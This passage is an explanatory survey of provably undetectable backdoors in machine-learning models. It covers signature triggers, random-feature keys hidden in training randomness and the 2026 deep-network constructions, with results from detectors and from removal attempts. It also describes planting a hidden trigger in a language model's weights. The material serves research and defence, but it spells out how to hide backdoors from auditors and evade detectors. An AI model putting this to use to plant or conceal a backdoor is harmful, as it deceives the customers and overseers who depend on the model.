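According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules in 2024 and put these directly into a language model's weights. Without the trigger, no user limited to efficient computation can make the model show its hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights.

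This guarantee is weaker than undetectability. An auditor can't find the backdoor by searching for prompts that set it off, but may still notice the added modules by examining the weights. The method doesn't require honest providers to obfuscate their models, and it avoids the enormous overhead of obfuscation because the modules are ordinary transformer weights.

### Working image classifiers

Ngo and colleagues built and tested the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They ran a signature verifier alongside ResNet-18, a standard network. The attacker hides a short message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the network's highest score with that of another label, so the answer changes.

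They tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger pictures in a thousand classes. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each model classified correctly.

| Pictures | Signature scheme | Honest model | Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | Backdoored model, valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
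| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Dilithium2 is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, but its signatures take 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so the researchers could use Dilithium2 only on ImageNet.

The network can be any ordinary classifier, and the proof is the one from 2022, so it covers only customers with query access. The trigger is also fragile. Misplacing the signature by a single pixel disables it. The researchers resized the ImageNet pictures before hiding the signatures, but a service that resized or compressed pictures after receiving them would probably destroy the trigger.

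Checking every picture for a signature also slows the model down. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify the picture. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues suggest reducing it by extracting the bits in parallel. A customer who knew how fast a model without the backdoor should be might notice the delay without ever finding a trigger. The definition of query access doesn't cover this, because it includes the model's answers but not how long they take.

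## A backdoor hidden in the random numbers used for training

The second family of constructions from Goldwasser and colleagues adds nothing to the model, unlike the signature check, which a bank can find by reading its model's weights. The dishonest provider, Snoogle, runs exactly the training program the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers the program draws at the start. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even when the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

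### Learning with random features

The first construction applies to random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. The training program fills that layer with random weights, never changes them, and learns only how much each hidden neuron, or feature, should count towards the answer.

An input x is a list of d numbers. For each feature i, the program draws a list g_i of d numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an offset b_i between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨g_i, x⟩ is what you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With m features, the classifier is

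h(x) = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(⟨g_m, x⟩ + b_m))]

A positive sum means "approve" and a negative one means "refuse". Only the weights w₁ to w_m depend on the data, and finding them is as quick as training a linear classifier. With enough features, the classifier approximates a kernel method, a slower classifier that measures how far each new input is from the training examples.

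Honestly generated g_i don't depend on the data, so the bank can't predict their values. It can only check whether they look like independent draws from a bell curve.

### One shift that flips every cosine

A cosine repeats whenever the quantity in the inner brackets grows by a whole number, and changes sign when it grows by a whole number plus one half. Snoogle therefore picks a secret list of numbers, the backdoor key, and draws every g_i so that ⟨g_i, key⟩ is close to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 or another such value. Adding the key to an input then changes the sign of every feature at once:

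cos(2π(⟨g_i, x + key⟩ + b_i)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips whatever weights the training found.

Suppose the key is (2, 1) and an applicant's data are (0.3, 0.5). For a feature with g = (0.9, 0.7) and offset 0.1, the inner product with x is 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62, and the offset makes it 0.72. The cosine of 0.72 of a full turn is −0.187. The key adds 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5, which makes 3.22, and the cosine becomes 0.187. Here is the same calculation for a model with three features:

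| g | ⟨g, key⟩ | Offset | Weight w | Cosine for x | Cosine for x + key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7) | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.187 | 0.187 |
| (−0.4, 1.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.482 | −0.482 |
| (0.5, −0.51) | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.000 | 0.996 |

The weighted sum goes from −0.428 to 0.427, so the refusal becomes an approval. The third feature doesn't flip perfectly, because its inner product with the key is 0.49 instead of 0.5. If every inner product is within a tolerance t of 0.5, the total of such errors can grow in proportion to √m × t. The theorem therefore assumes that the classifier's sum is never extremely close to zero, and Snoogle has to choose t small enough to stay within that margin.

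Subtracting the key works as well as adding it. Adding it twice restores the original answer, because two halves make a whole number.

The key can be zero in most positions, so that the trigger changes only a few entries of the input. A key with k nonzero entries has length 2√k, so those entries change by about 2 units each. The attack also needs a kind of data that still makes sense after such a change. For example, Snoogle can alter the brightness of a scanned payslip, but it can't add 1.3 to an applicant's number of children, because that has to be a whole number.

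### Continuous Learning With Errors

The simplest way for Snoogle to draw the g_i is to generate ordinary random lists and throw away those whose inner product with the key isn't close enough to a half. The lists that remain still follow a bell curve in every direction perpendicular to the key. Along the key, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows the key's direction can see the layers immediately, but they blur quickly when viewed along other directions. For a key with ten nonzero entries, less than 1% of the pattern remains at five degrees from the key's direction.

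Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, studied how hard it is to find such layers. Their problem, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), starts with many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of n random numbers from a bell curve. There are two possibilities for z. It may be a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. Or it may be

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e, with the whole-number part dropped,

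where u is a secret direction, γ is a fixed number and e is a small random error. If γ⟨y, u⟩ is 3.41 and e is 0.01, then z is 0.42. The task is to decide which kind of pairs you have. If you keep only the pairs in which z is close to one half, and then discard z, the remaining lists y form pancakes with the key γu. An efficient way to recognise pancakes would therefore solve CLWE.

Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is hard if lattice problems are. If γ is at least 2√n and the error isn't too small, an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. This is a worst-case guarantee, because a solver that succeeds only on randomly generated pairs would be enough to handle even the hardest lattices. Since the resulting algorithm is quantum, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the lattice problems are hard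 for quantum computers too. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a simpler proof that starts from ordinary Learning With Errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small errors. That problem is central to the US government's post-quantum standards.

Now suppose someone had an efficient detector for Snoogle's models. They could use it to recognise pancakes:

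1. They take a collection of lists that may be ordinary or may be pancakes.
2. They use the lists as g₁ to g_m, draw the offsets, and run the normal training program on any data they like.
3. They give the finished model to the detector.

Step 2 produces an honest model if the lists are ordinary, and exactly the model that Snoogle would have made if they are pancakes. A detector that could tell these models apart could therefore also tell ordinary lists from pancakes, which by the earlier steps would lead to an algorithm for lattice problems.

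### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors, such as the spectral signatures Tran and colleagues used to find poisoned pictures, look for a direction in which the data vary unusually. Cutting a bell curve into many thin layers hardly changes its variance. The difference is less than 10⁻⁵⁰ for a key with ten nonzero entries, according to a formula from Bruna and colleagues. Measuring a difference that small would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ features, while a model may have a few thousand.

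They also proved that a broad class of tests, those that use only averages over the data, would need an enormous number of measurements or extremely high precision to detect the backdoor. This result doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard.

Snoogle must leave some error in the layers. If every inner product with the key were exactly a whole number plus one half, an auditor could recover the key with LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. LLL finds whole-number combinations of the g_i that almost cancel out. For these combinations, the unknown whole numbers in the inner products no longer matter, which leaves ordinary linear equations for the key. Small random errors prevent this because the combinations multiply the errors by very large numbers.

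### The backdoor in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper contains no implementation. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built the cosine version with two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software. Its main model had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with ten nonzero entries. The model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honest model.

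With a tolerance of 0.1, the key flipped between 83% and 87% of answers. Under the theorem, it should flip nearly all of them. It fell short because this tolerance gives an error of about 3.5 (√1,200 × 0.1), which is too large for many inputs. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised the rate to 99.9%. At such tolerances, discarding unsuitable lists is very slow, taking up to 100 million attempts for the largest keys, so Collins and colleagues derived a formula for drawing suitable lists directly.

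They compared backdoored and honest models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the answers, and found no significant difference. As a control, they ran the same tests on two honest models and again found none. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a model someone had tampered with. The tests on the weights also measured overall properties, such as the shape of the distribution, which the layers barely affect. These tests would probably miss even a backdoor that a lattice algorithm could find.

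Collins and colleagues say that their experiments, which used at most 128 inputs and 40 nonzero key entries, are no evidence of security at these sizes. They chose the sizes for convenience. The hardness proof depends on the number of nonzero entries, because the other entries of each g_i are ordinary noise that anyone could add. A small trigger therefore needs a very long input. If security required 500 nonzero entries, and Snoogle wanted the key to be nonzero on only √d of the d inputs, d would have to be 250,000. A loan form has far fewer values than that, though a colour picture of about 290 × 290 pixels has enough.

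### A version with ReLU features

Goldwasser and colleagues' general recipe requires the provider to draw random features in a way that hides a secret but that no efficient test can distinguish from the normal way. Their second example uses the features ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩). The network outputs "approve" if the average feature exceeds a threshold, which is the only number that training sets.

An honest program draws each g_i from N(0, I), so its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Snoogle draws each g_i from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret unit vector with few nonzero entries. The g_i then have variance 1 + θ along v, slightly more than the variance of 1 in every perpendicular direction.

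The trigger adds λv, a multiple of v, to the input. This spreads out the inner products ⟨g_i, x⟩ and so raises the average feature, which is σ/√(2π) when the inner products have standard deviation σ. For example, with θ = 0.5, λ = 3 and an input of length 1 perpendicular to v, the trigger raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 and the average feature from 0.40 to 1.52. The trigger only raises the average feature, so Snoogle can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse.

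The same arithmetic shows a weakness in this construction. In an honest network of this kind, the average feature is roughly the length of the input divided by √(2π), so the network does little more than measure length. Anyone can raise the average to 1.60 by making the input four times as long, which is also a change of size 3, although the key changes fewer entries. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction, and suggest that such a network might serve as a starting point for further training.

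### Sparse PCA and planted cliques

To detect the ReLU backdoor, an auditor has to notice the stretch. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, and sparse PCA restricts the search to directions with few nonzero entries. If the network has as many features as inputs, chance alone produces a direction with a measured variance of about 4, so a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out.

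The auditor could also check the inputs one at a time. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 features, the measured variance for each input fluctuates by about 0.014. If v has five equal nonzero entries and θ is 0.5, the variance for those inputs is 0.1 too high, which is easy to detect. With 100 equal nonzero entries, it is only 0.005 too high, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Snoogle therefore can't make v very sparse unless it also weakens the stretch.

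The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. Among a million people, each pair is friends with probability one half. Someone may then have secretly chosen 100 of them and made them all friends with one another, forming a clique. Chance almost never produces a clique of even 40, so a search with unlimited time would reveal the planted one. The planted clique conjecture holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. Brennan and Bresler proved in 2019 that a good enough detector for sparse PCA would refute the conjecture. Unlike the hardness of CLWE, the conjecture has no worst-case guarantee and concerns only random graphs.

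The ReLU backdoor is also less well hidden. Eggen and colleagues point out that an auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. In planted clique, for example, planting a group of 100 adds about 2,500 friendships to a total that normally varies by about 350,000, so counting friendships gives an advantage of about 0.3%. That advantage also shrinks too slowly to be negligible as the population grows.

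Such a small advantage is almost useless in a single case but adds up over many, as with the coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A provider that sold the ReLU backdoor to many customers would therefore risk detection if those customers pooled their models.

### Honest code and honest data are not enough

Suppose the bank insists on a public training program, supplies all the data, and asks Snoogle for the random numbers it used. The bank then reruns the training and gets exactly the same weights. Every check succeeds, because Snoogle did nothing wrong after the program started. It could even have chosen the key before the bank sent any data.

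A better training method wouldn't help either, because the cosine construction works with any procedure for finding the weights w, including those that certify a linear classifier against small changes to its input features. Those certificates cover only small changes, whereas the key flips all the features at once.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data would not rule out this backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. In this method those numbers determine the whole hidden layer, although most customers would think of them as the least important part of the process.

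### Is the key worth having?

Snoogle couldn't keep its business for long with the cosine backdoor, because the trigger is the same for everyone. An applicant can find the trigger by subtracting the original application from the altered one, then use it on any other application or sell it. The signature backdoor avoids this by requiring a new signature each time. Collins and colleagues add that a bank might notice the same difference recurring in its logs, even if nothing in the model looks suspicious.

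Bogdanov and colleagues report a more serious problem, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder's best manipulation with the best an efficient outsider can achieve, so a strength of 1 means the key gives no advantage. The cosine backdoor scores below 1. This undercuts the 2022 paper's argument that the key changes an input far less than an ordinary adversarial example would.

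The experiments by Collins and colleagues make the objection easy to believe. As a check, they added random keys of the same kind as the real one, and these flipped about 49% of answers. They concluded that the real key was special because it flipped nearly all of them. But an applicant needs only one approval, and if each random attempt has an independent 49% chance of flipping the answer, ten attempts will all fail only about once in 800 cases.

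The attempted changes to the input could probably be much smaller too. For honest features, the correlation between a feature's values at two inputs a distance r apart is e^(−2π²r²). At a distance of 0.5 this is only 0.7%, so the two inputs give the classifier almost unrelated features. The key in the main experiment was about 6.3 long, more than twelve times that distance. A classifier this sensitive is easy to manipulate even without a backdoor.

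The key still has some practical advantages. It works on almost every input at the first attempt, and its holder never has to query the model. This could matter if the bank allows each applicant only one application.

The objection also doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. Unless the lattice problems are easy, there is no efficient, general test for hidden structure in a network's random weights. Customers therefore can't rule out a planted key by inspecting this kind of model.

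It is less clear how far this extends to the models people normally buy. Most training programs start from random weights and then change all of them, which might destroy such a delicate pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept and left open whether a provider could hide a key in the starting weights that would survive such training.

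## The 2026 constructions for deep networks

The random-features backdoor survives because training never changes the layer that contains it, but most deep networks have no such layer. Three papers from 2026 work around this. Bogdanov and colleagues keep the first layer random and fixed, and train everything after it. Choudhary and colleagues plant backdoors after training by editing the network's last layers, as do Eggen and colleagues. None of the three hides a key in starting weights that training then changes, so they don't answer the question that Goldwasser and colleagues left open.

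### A key that makes changes disappear

In the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the key is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the input. Adding the key to any input changes the input a lot but hardly changes the output, whereas the earlier backdoors use a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has four inputs with weights 0.82, −0.31, 1.45 and 0.33, and the key is (1, −1, −1, 1). For the input (3, 5, 2, 4), the neuron's weighted sum is 5.13. Adding the key changes the input to (4, 4, 1, 5) and the sum to 5.14. Adding 1 to every input instead would raise the sum to 7.42.

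This could matter wherever someone relies on a network to detect differences. Say the bank's network turns each scanned payslip into a list of numbers, and the bank compares these lists to check that a file hasn't changed since the applicant first sent it. Someone with the key could alter every pixel without the bank noticing. They could even add such a large multiple of the key that nobody could read the payslip, and its list would still match the original's. But the key is a random pattern that looks like grain in a photograph, so they couldn't use it to turn a salary of $3,000 into $8,000. They also couldn't choose the network's answer. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a provider could hide a stronger form of control.

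Finding a key for one neuron means splitting its weights into two piles with nearly equal totals. In the example, 0.82, 0.31 and 0.33 add up to 1.46, and the other pile adds up to 1.45. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, so some choice almost always makes the totals extremely close, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. In a layer with m neurons, the same signs have to balance all m lists of weights at once.

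The provider avoids the search by choosing the key first. It draws an ordinary random list of weights for each neuron, then adds or subtracts a small multiple of the key so that the total almost cancels. With 10,000 inputs, this changes each weight by about 0.01, while a typical weight is about 1 in size.

The resulting layers don't follow quite the same distribution as honest ones. A layer with 12 working keys is 20% more likely to come out of this procedure than one with 10, because the provider could have started from any of the 12. Most of the proof shows that the number of working keys varies little from one random layer to another.

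### Backdoor strength and the two bounds

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output change that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs) / (largest output change from adding the key)

The outsider has all the weights and may choose any two inputs. If the best change they can achieve is 0.03, and the key never causes a change of more than 0.0001, the strength is 0.03 / 0.0001 = 300.

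The theorem gives two bounds, and both depend on how far the first layer compresses its n inputs into m outputs. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), and the strength grows roughly like 2 to the power n/m. With constants, logarithms and some smaller factors dropped, the numbers look like this:

| Inputs per output (n/m) | Distance √(m/n) | 2 to the power n/m |
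|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

It is easy to make the backdoor strong but hard to hide it well. To reach a ratio of 10,000, a network for colour pictures of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels would have to compress three million values into 300.

A better proof couldn't lower the distance much, because an auditor can get an advantage of the same order simply by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights. With 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs, an honest total averages 200,000 with a standard deviation of about 630, while the backdoored average is 100 lower. The advantage is only about 6% on one network, but 400 customers who pooled their totals would see a shift of about three standard deviations.

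The omitted factors matter when n/m is modest. The full bound divides 2^(n/m) by √(nm), and again by a measure of how unevenly the later layers affect different changes. Leaky ReLU at its usual setting can shrink a change by a factor of 100 in each layer. For a two-layer network with 2,000 inputs and 100 first-layer outputs, the guaranteed strength is about 0.2, which is too small to guarantee anything. With 4,000 inputs, it is about 170,000.

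### The kind of network the theorem covers

The first layer must be a fixed random matrix with fewer outputs than inputs. This is an accepted way to compress data because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs, but few customers ask for it. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses.

The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink changes too much. Then, if the whole network gives nearly equal outputs for two inputs, the first layer must do so too. An efficient way to find such pairs would therefore break the first layer and solve the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. The limit on shrinking also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. An ordinary classifier usually has such a layer because it ends in a handful of labels.

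Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST. A simple classifier using these lists labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they greyed the pictures to leave room for a scaled-up key. Adding this key to a picture of an ankle boot changed its list far less than replacing it with a picture of another ankle boot did.

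The demonstration is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is hidden. Its first layer maps 784 pixels to 256 outputs, a ratio of about 3, so √(m/n) is 0.57. The researchers left the exact distance for future work.

They measured strength separately, on single layers with 100 inputs. Three search algorithms looked for the smallest output change they could find:

| Outputs | Change from the planted key | Best of the three algorithms |
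|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The key is hundreds of millions of times better, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly a billion. But they got these figures by planting far better keys than an honest layer of this size would contain. An auditor with unlimited time could try every key and recognise the tampering, so these layers are not statistically undetectable, though they may still be computationally undetectable. In tests with up to 50 inputs, the lattice algorithm LLL failed to find the key as long as the provider didn't make the cancellation too exact, but nobody has proved that this holds in general.

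### The key as proof of who trained a model

An honest trainer could use the same key to prove that a model is theirs. They keep it secret until a dispute arises, then give it to a judge, who needs only query access to the model. The judge sends the model two inputs, one all zeros and the other the key. If the outputs are almost the same, the judge can conclude that the claimant planted the key, because nobody else could have found one efficiently, even with all the weights.

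After that the key is public, and anyone can repeat the demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove they know a key without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect an efficient version here because the statement to prove is simple.

A thief with the weights could probably spoil the evidence. In the Fashion-MNIST network, random noise of about 4% on each first-layer weight should hardly affect accuracy, but it would make adding the key as noticeable as brightening a single pixel by one step. A copy trained on the model's answers would have a different first layer and no key.

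### A sparse signal under added noise

Choudhary and colleagues attack the image classifiers that people download from public repositories. Each classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more final layers, which turn the features into scores for the labels. The attack does not change the encoder.

In ResNet-18, the encoder produces 512 features, and each label has a list w of 512 weights in the final layer. The attacker picks a secret direction s in which only 22 of the 512 entries are nonzero. They then search for a trigger, a faint pattern that changes no colour value by more than 24 out of 255 and pushes the features of any picture along s. Finally, they replace each label's weights with

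w + noise + ξs

where ξ is a random number for that label, and the label the attacker wants gets the largest one. If the trigger moves the features by βs, it raises each label's score by about βξ, so the chosen label gains most. Features of clean pictures have little in common with s, so their scores should barely change. In networks with several final layers, each layer passes the signal on to a new secret direction in the next.

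The proof requires the noise. Without the ξs term, the formula describes the trained network with only noise added, which Choudhary and colleagues use as their honest model. Distinguishing the honest model from the backdoored one is then the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture holds.

The experiments covered three networks and three image datasets, with ten runs of each combination. ViT, a Vision Transformer, applies the transformer design to patches of an image. The last column gives the trigger's success rate after the customer fine-tunes the final layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

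| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Trigger success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
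| House numbers | ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Road signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Road signs | ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and had no effect in two others, and a customer can't tell which case they are in. Accuracy on clean pictures recovers quickly either way, which could persuade a customer that the model is now safe.

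Three detectors also did poorly. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers in the picture, FeatureRE searches among the network's features, and UNICORN searches both. Their average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, or 0.12 overall. Even that is partly due to chance, because the researchers ignored the sign of each difference. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16 on samples of ten. FeatureRE usually flagged every model or none. UNICORN did better in some tests, such as the one on the Vision Transformer for road signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and no clean ones.

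None of this tests the theorem, because the planted signals were far too strong. The proof requires the variance of ξ, measured in units of the noise variance, to stay well below a threshold. For ResNet-18 with ten labels, the formula gives a threshold of about 17, but the experiments used values above 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns how the variance grows as networks get wider, and that their values grow no faster than it allows. But a customer receives a network of one particular width. At these strengths, the signal is typically several times as long as the noise meant to hide it, so someone who also had the original weights could subtract them and see the changes line up in one direction.

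### Amplifying what the network has already learned

A network that distinguishes deer from horses must already contain a direction that separates them. Eggen and colleagues use such a direction as the key instead of adding a random one.

The attacker inserts an extra layer just before the output and trains the network normally, then records the layer's outputs for pictures of deer and horses and fits the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. To make the key, the attacker takes the direction perpendicular to this boundary and sets all but its largest 10% of entries to zero. The attacker then stretches the layer's weights along the key and merges the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual architecture. The trigger is a faint pattern that, when added to a picture of a deer, shifts the picture's features along the key.

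They tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. These are six of their 16 results:

| Network | Wrong answer the attacker wants | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, backdoored | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deer as horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% |
| ResNet-18 | One white blood cell as another | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
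| ResNet-18 | Slide background as debris | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| ViT | One white blood cell as another | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| ViT | Melanoma as a benign growth | 52% | 97% | 75% → 76% |
| ViT | Fat tissue as slide background | 96% | 100% | 94% → 94% |

In the last row the backdoor adds almost nothing, because the trigger nearly always works on the clean model too. The clean column may understate what an outsider could do, since the researchers designed each trigger for the backdoored model. Neither they nor Choudhary and colleagues measured backdoor strength, so it isn't clear how much an attacker gains over someone who downloads the model and computes a trigger for it.

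To try to remove the backdoors, the researchers pruned idle neurons, clipped large weights and added noise to the weights, stopping each time before clean accuracy had fallen by more than five points. In most cases the trigger still worked more than 70% of the time. One backdoor's success rate fell from 88% to 35% with clipping but rose to 99% with pruning. Pruning reduced another's from 98% to 44%. Neural Cleanse identified none of the 16 backdoors. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single picture, found patterns that worked for innocent labels as well as the attacker's. The researchers also report high success rates after five rounds of fine-tuning, though they accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor.

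These constructions have no proof of undetectability, only a conjecture that no practical test would work in some settings. The 2022 proof needs a random key, but here an auditor can estimate the key by fitting the same boundaries. With ten labels, there are only 45 pairs to check. However, the auditor doesn't know how strong each direction would be in an honest network. Even without a backdoor, trained weights vary more in some directions than in others, so a strong direction may be only a useful feature. Eggen and colleagues assume that the customer can't train clean models for comparison, but a customer who could train even a few might have a workable test.

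### Which model counts as honest?

The three papers compare their backdoored models with different honest ones.

| Paper | Honest model | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A network with a fixed random first layer | Proof without assumptions, up to a distance of about √(m/n) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A trained network with random noise added | Proof if sparse PCA is hard and the signal is weak enough |
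| Eggen and colleagues | A network straight from ordinary training | Conjecture |

Eggen and colleagues object to the noisy reference model because ordinary training never produces one. Choudhary and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model is clean if it behaves like a clean model. If the noise is small enough, it doesn't change the network's answers, so a sound detector must accept the noisy network as clean. No efficient detector can then flag the backdoored network much more often than the noisy one. In their tests, the noisy and original networks gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures.

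This defence holds against a detector that looks for backdoors, but the bank only needs to know whether Snoogle delivered what an honest provider would have. If honest providers don't add noise to finished networks, the bank can reject any model that shows signs of it. It would wrongly reject clean models with added noise, but nobody is selling those. The theorem doesn't establish whether an auditor can detect the noise itself. The objection would no longer hold if adding noise became normal practice. The obfuscation backdoor similarly depends on honest firms obfuscating their models.

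Eggen and colleagues also object that the construction relies on ReLU, which many modern networks have replaced. This objection matters less, because the construction needs ReLU only when the signal has to pass through several final layers. The ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer in the experiments each have one final layer.

### What an accuracy test can catch

A customer who knows what accuracy to expect could have rejected several of these models without looking for a backdoor. On the house-number dataset, an honest ResNet-18 classifies about 943 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, give or take seven, while the backdoored one classifies about 852 correctly. Adding noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so this model is detectable by the paper's own definition. This is expected because the signal is far above the theorem's threshold.

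On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered the Vision Transformers' accuracy by only 0.2 points. Accuracy varies by about that much between honest training runs, so it would not reveal the backdoor even on a very large test set.

It is also easier to know what accuracy to expect from a standard network trained on public pictures than from a loan classifier trained on a bank's private records. The bank might train a simple model in-house to set a minimum, but a backdoored model that had lost nine points of accuracy could still beat it.

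A provider can also hide much of the accuracy loss. Eggen and colleagues varied how far they stretched the weights in one blood-cell model. The strongest setting made the trigger work every time but cut accuracy from 98% to 81%. At one-fortieth of that strength, the trigger still worked 88% of the time, with no measurable loss of accuracy. In Choudhary and colleagues' small convolutional network, one pass of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the honest model's 80.2%, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. The provider could do this fine-tuning before delivering the model.

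## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can treat every model as if it had one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They put a small program between the customer and the suspect model. The program queries the model at random inputs and calculates a safe answer from the outputs, without looking at the weights or trying to detect a backdoor.

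### Correcting a linear function

Computer scientists developed this idea in the 1980s to correct programs that give wrong answers on a few inputs. Suppose the right answers come from a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the customer picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither query is likely to be an input where the trainer planted a wrong answer.

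For example, let the inputs and outputs be whole numbers from 0 to 100 that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 101 counts as 0. The right function is 3x, but the trainer has made the model answer 7 instead of 60 at x = 20.

| Random r | Model's answer at 20 + r | Model's answer at r | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 49 | −41, which wraps to 60 |
| 7 | 81 | 21 | 60 |
| 93 | 36 | 77 | −41, which wraps to 60 |
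| 20 | 19 | 7 (planted) | 12 |

Only r = 0 and r = 20 lead to the planted answer, so a random r fails 2 times in 101. A majority vote over three random attempts fails at most about 0.12% of the time, while a customer who asks about 20 directly gets the wrong answer every time.

The method depends on the wrap-around, which makes 20 + r just as random as r. Real quantities such as incomes don't wrap around, so the distribution of x + r depends on x, and x + r may fall outside the range the model was trained for. A trainer who knows x can then corrupt the model's outputs at the values x + r is likely to take.

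### Two points on a line

For ordinary numbers, the program instead picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the outputs at those two inputs determine the output at x. If the model returns 52 at a distance of 0.8 from x and 54 at a distance of 0.9, the rate is 20 per unit, and the output at x is 52 − 0.8 × 20 = 36. The program repeats this along other random lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs don't affect the result.

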